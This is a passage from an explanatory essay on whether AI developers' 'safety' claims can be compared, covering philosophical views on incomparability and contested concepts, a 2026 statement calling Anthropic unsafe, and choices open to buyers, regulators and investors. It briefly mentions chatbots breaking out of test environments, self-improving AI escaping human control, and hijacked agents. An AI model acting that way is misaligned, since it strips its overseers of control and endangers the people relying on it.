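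Closed and open releases may also be impossible to rank. If a thoughtful person can't say which is safer, a slightly better filter on the closed model probably won't settle the question. It would in the toy example, because the totals are exactly equal at *p* = 0.5 and any improvement breaks the tie. That exactness comes from the invented unit, and a real safety score with two decimal places can mislead people in the same way.

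Not all philosophers accept parity. John Broome argued in 1997 that such cases are vague: "more creative", like "bald", has no sharp boundary, so there may be no fact about whether it applies to a given pair. Chang's step-by-step argument closely resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. A person choosing a chatbot can leave this unresolved, because on either view more calculation won't identify a better option.

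People who cannot rank two claims still have to choose between them. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) discusses the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. The donkey could have chosen either one, because it only needed a haystack that was not worse than any other available, even if it couldn't identify the best.

### Whether "safety" is contested or just ambiguous

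*Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, offers another explanation for disputes that never end. Gallie imagined a sport in which every team has its own style of play and no rule decides which style is best. Each team's supporters keep trying to persuade everyone else that theirs are the true champions. Gallie thought "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work like this, and that people can argue about them reasonably for ever. He set out seven conditions for such concepts, and "safety" meets them to varying degrees.

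| Gallie's condition | "Safe" as AI developers use it |
|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Yes. No developer advertises itself as unsafe |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. They include secure weights, honest answers and protection from abuse of power |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes. Amodei and Zuckerberg do |
| New circumstances can change what counts | Yes. Few people worried in 2022 about chatbots breaking out of test environments |
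| Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and uses it against them | Mostly. Musk and Zuckerberg attack rivals' versions as dangerous |
| All sides trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept | Only some of them |
| Continued rivalry between the uses plausibly improves the achievement | Doubtful |

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from merely confused ones, so they matter most here. The best candidate for an original example is OpenAI's founding promise in 2015 to build AI for the benefit of humanity, free of the need to make money, and to spread it broadly. Musk sued over that promise, Altman says OpenAI is keeping it, and Anthropic's founders left because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. All three can claim to be the ones carrying it on. But neither Zuckerberg nor the Pentagon appeals to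 the OpenAI of 2015.

Amodei's "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safest, is almost exactly the kind of rivalry Gallie had in mind. But weaker commitments have spread as well as better practices, and competition to be first may undo any progress this rivalry brings.

A simpler diagnosis is that "safe" is ambiguous, as "bank" is. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether the disagreement goes away. Without "safe", Anthropic might say that its filters make a biological attack less likely, and Meta might say that its open models make a monopoly less likely. Both statements could be true, and neither company has to deny the other's, so much of the disagreement does go away.

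Defining "safer" more precisely would not settle whether to publish the weights of a model that makes attacks more likely and monopolies less likely. The argument that developers only mean different things by the word is therefore strong for advertisements and weak for policy. It also doesn't explain why companies compete to use the word. Recruits, customers and officials respond to "safe", and a developer that settled for "less likely to cause a pandemic" would lose some of that goodwill to its rivals.

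### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, people who agree on very little signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that included the line "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to appeal to investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers' announcement also said Anthropic was pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

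The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They also include Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres signed two months after attacking the AI safety movement in *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) and describing the publicity around Coxon's resignation as an apparently coordinated effort by its members. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

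Soares explains his reasoning most fully. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he judges Anthropic by its own leaders' beliefs. He isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you'd do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. An accelerationist can't share that reasoning, and presumably signed because of the charge about amassing power.

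The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized" in 1995. People may agree to protect an endangered species, for example, while disagreeing about why it matters. Such agreements let a divided society act, but they break down when a question depends on the reasons behind them. If Anthropic offered to publish the weights of its best model, some open-source advocates would celebrate and Soares would be appalled. If it offered to shut down, their reactions might be reversed.

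When people with incompatible premises agree, it suggests that their verdict doesn't depend on any one theory of what safety is, much as a partial ranking keeps only the comparisons that every measure supports. But the organisers wrote one text and gathered people willing to sign it, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of experts agree. Having a Fields Medal also doesn't show that a signatory knows how Anthropic runs its security. Some signatories have had ties to a rival company. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser in 2023.

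The individual charges are better evidence than the signatures because readers can check them without taking a side on what safety means. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. The claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, since Anthropic published the new policy and Khlaaf criticised the change at the time as "a strategic announcement". Mowshowitz (2026) supports the charge about self-improvement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus. He concludes that "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it.

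Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. But after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mowshowitz judged a draft federal bill that leaked from the company in October 2026 to be stronger than the main alternative in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden a lot of state law. None of this proves the charge that Anthropic's motive for lobbying was its own benefit.

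The Statement also gives no baseline for comparison. It calls Anthropic unsafe but does not say that any rival is safer, so it does not support switching to Grok, for example. Its introduction says the rivals are racing too. Its particular complaint is that only Anthropic sells itself as a safety company.

Ten days later, Anthropic answered its safety critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This is a claim about Anthropic's effect on the industry and doesn't address the charge that the company had weakened its own pledges.

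Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This can be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 per cent chance of then losing control of it. A careless rival has a 10 per cent chance of being first and, if it gets there first, a 30 per cent chance of losing control. The careful company accounts for 5 percentage points of risk and the careless one for 3. The researchers Adler knows and Anthropic's spokesperson may therefore be answering different questions.

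### What a buyer, a regulator and an investor can decide

A buyer can compare products on the harms that matter to it, without deciding what safety means for everyone. A law firm choosing an AI agent, for example, can list harms such as leaked client files, hijacked agents and invented citations, and reject any product that is worse than another on all of them. If two products remain and neither is clearly better, the firm can choose between them on price or contract terms. It should record its reasons, because the next version of each product may change the answer. If a partner objects to buying from a military supplier, the firm's members will have to settle that among themselves, because no benchmark can resolve it.

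A regulator can settle more of the factual disputes than anyone else, because it can order companies to run the same test and hand over the results. It can also check whether a developer kept its own promises, and set minimum standards, which don't require ranking the companies that pass. Deciding how much weight each kind of harm gets is a job for legislators, who sometimes do it without saying so. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, which in effect equates one death or serious injury with $20 million of property damage. The rate is public, so people who dislike it can vote for someone who would change it. The law has no such rate for concentration of power.

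An investor can ask what a company's idea of safety will cost or earn, whether or not the idea is correct. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "political backlash" because of the company's views on safety. An investor can roughly estimate the cost of such a backlash, or of a delay in training. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed training on its own, so investors should allow for more such surprises.

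The share price is a poor measure of the worst danger. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that the filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so investors have little reason to pay less for the shares because of that risk. Shareholders will also struggle to replace the directors, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share. Investors who want Anthropic to take more or less care can do little except decide whether to own the stock.
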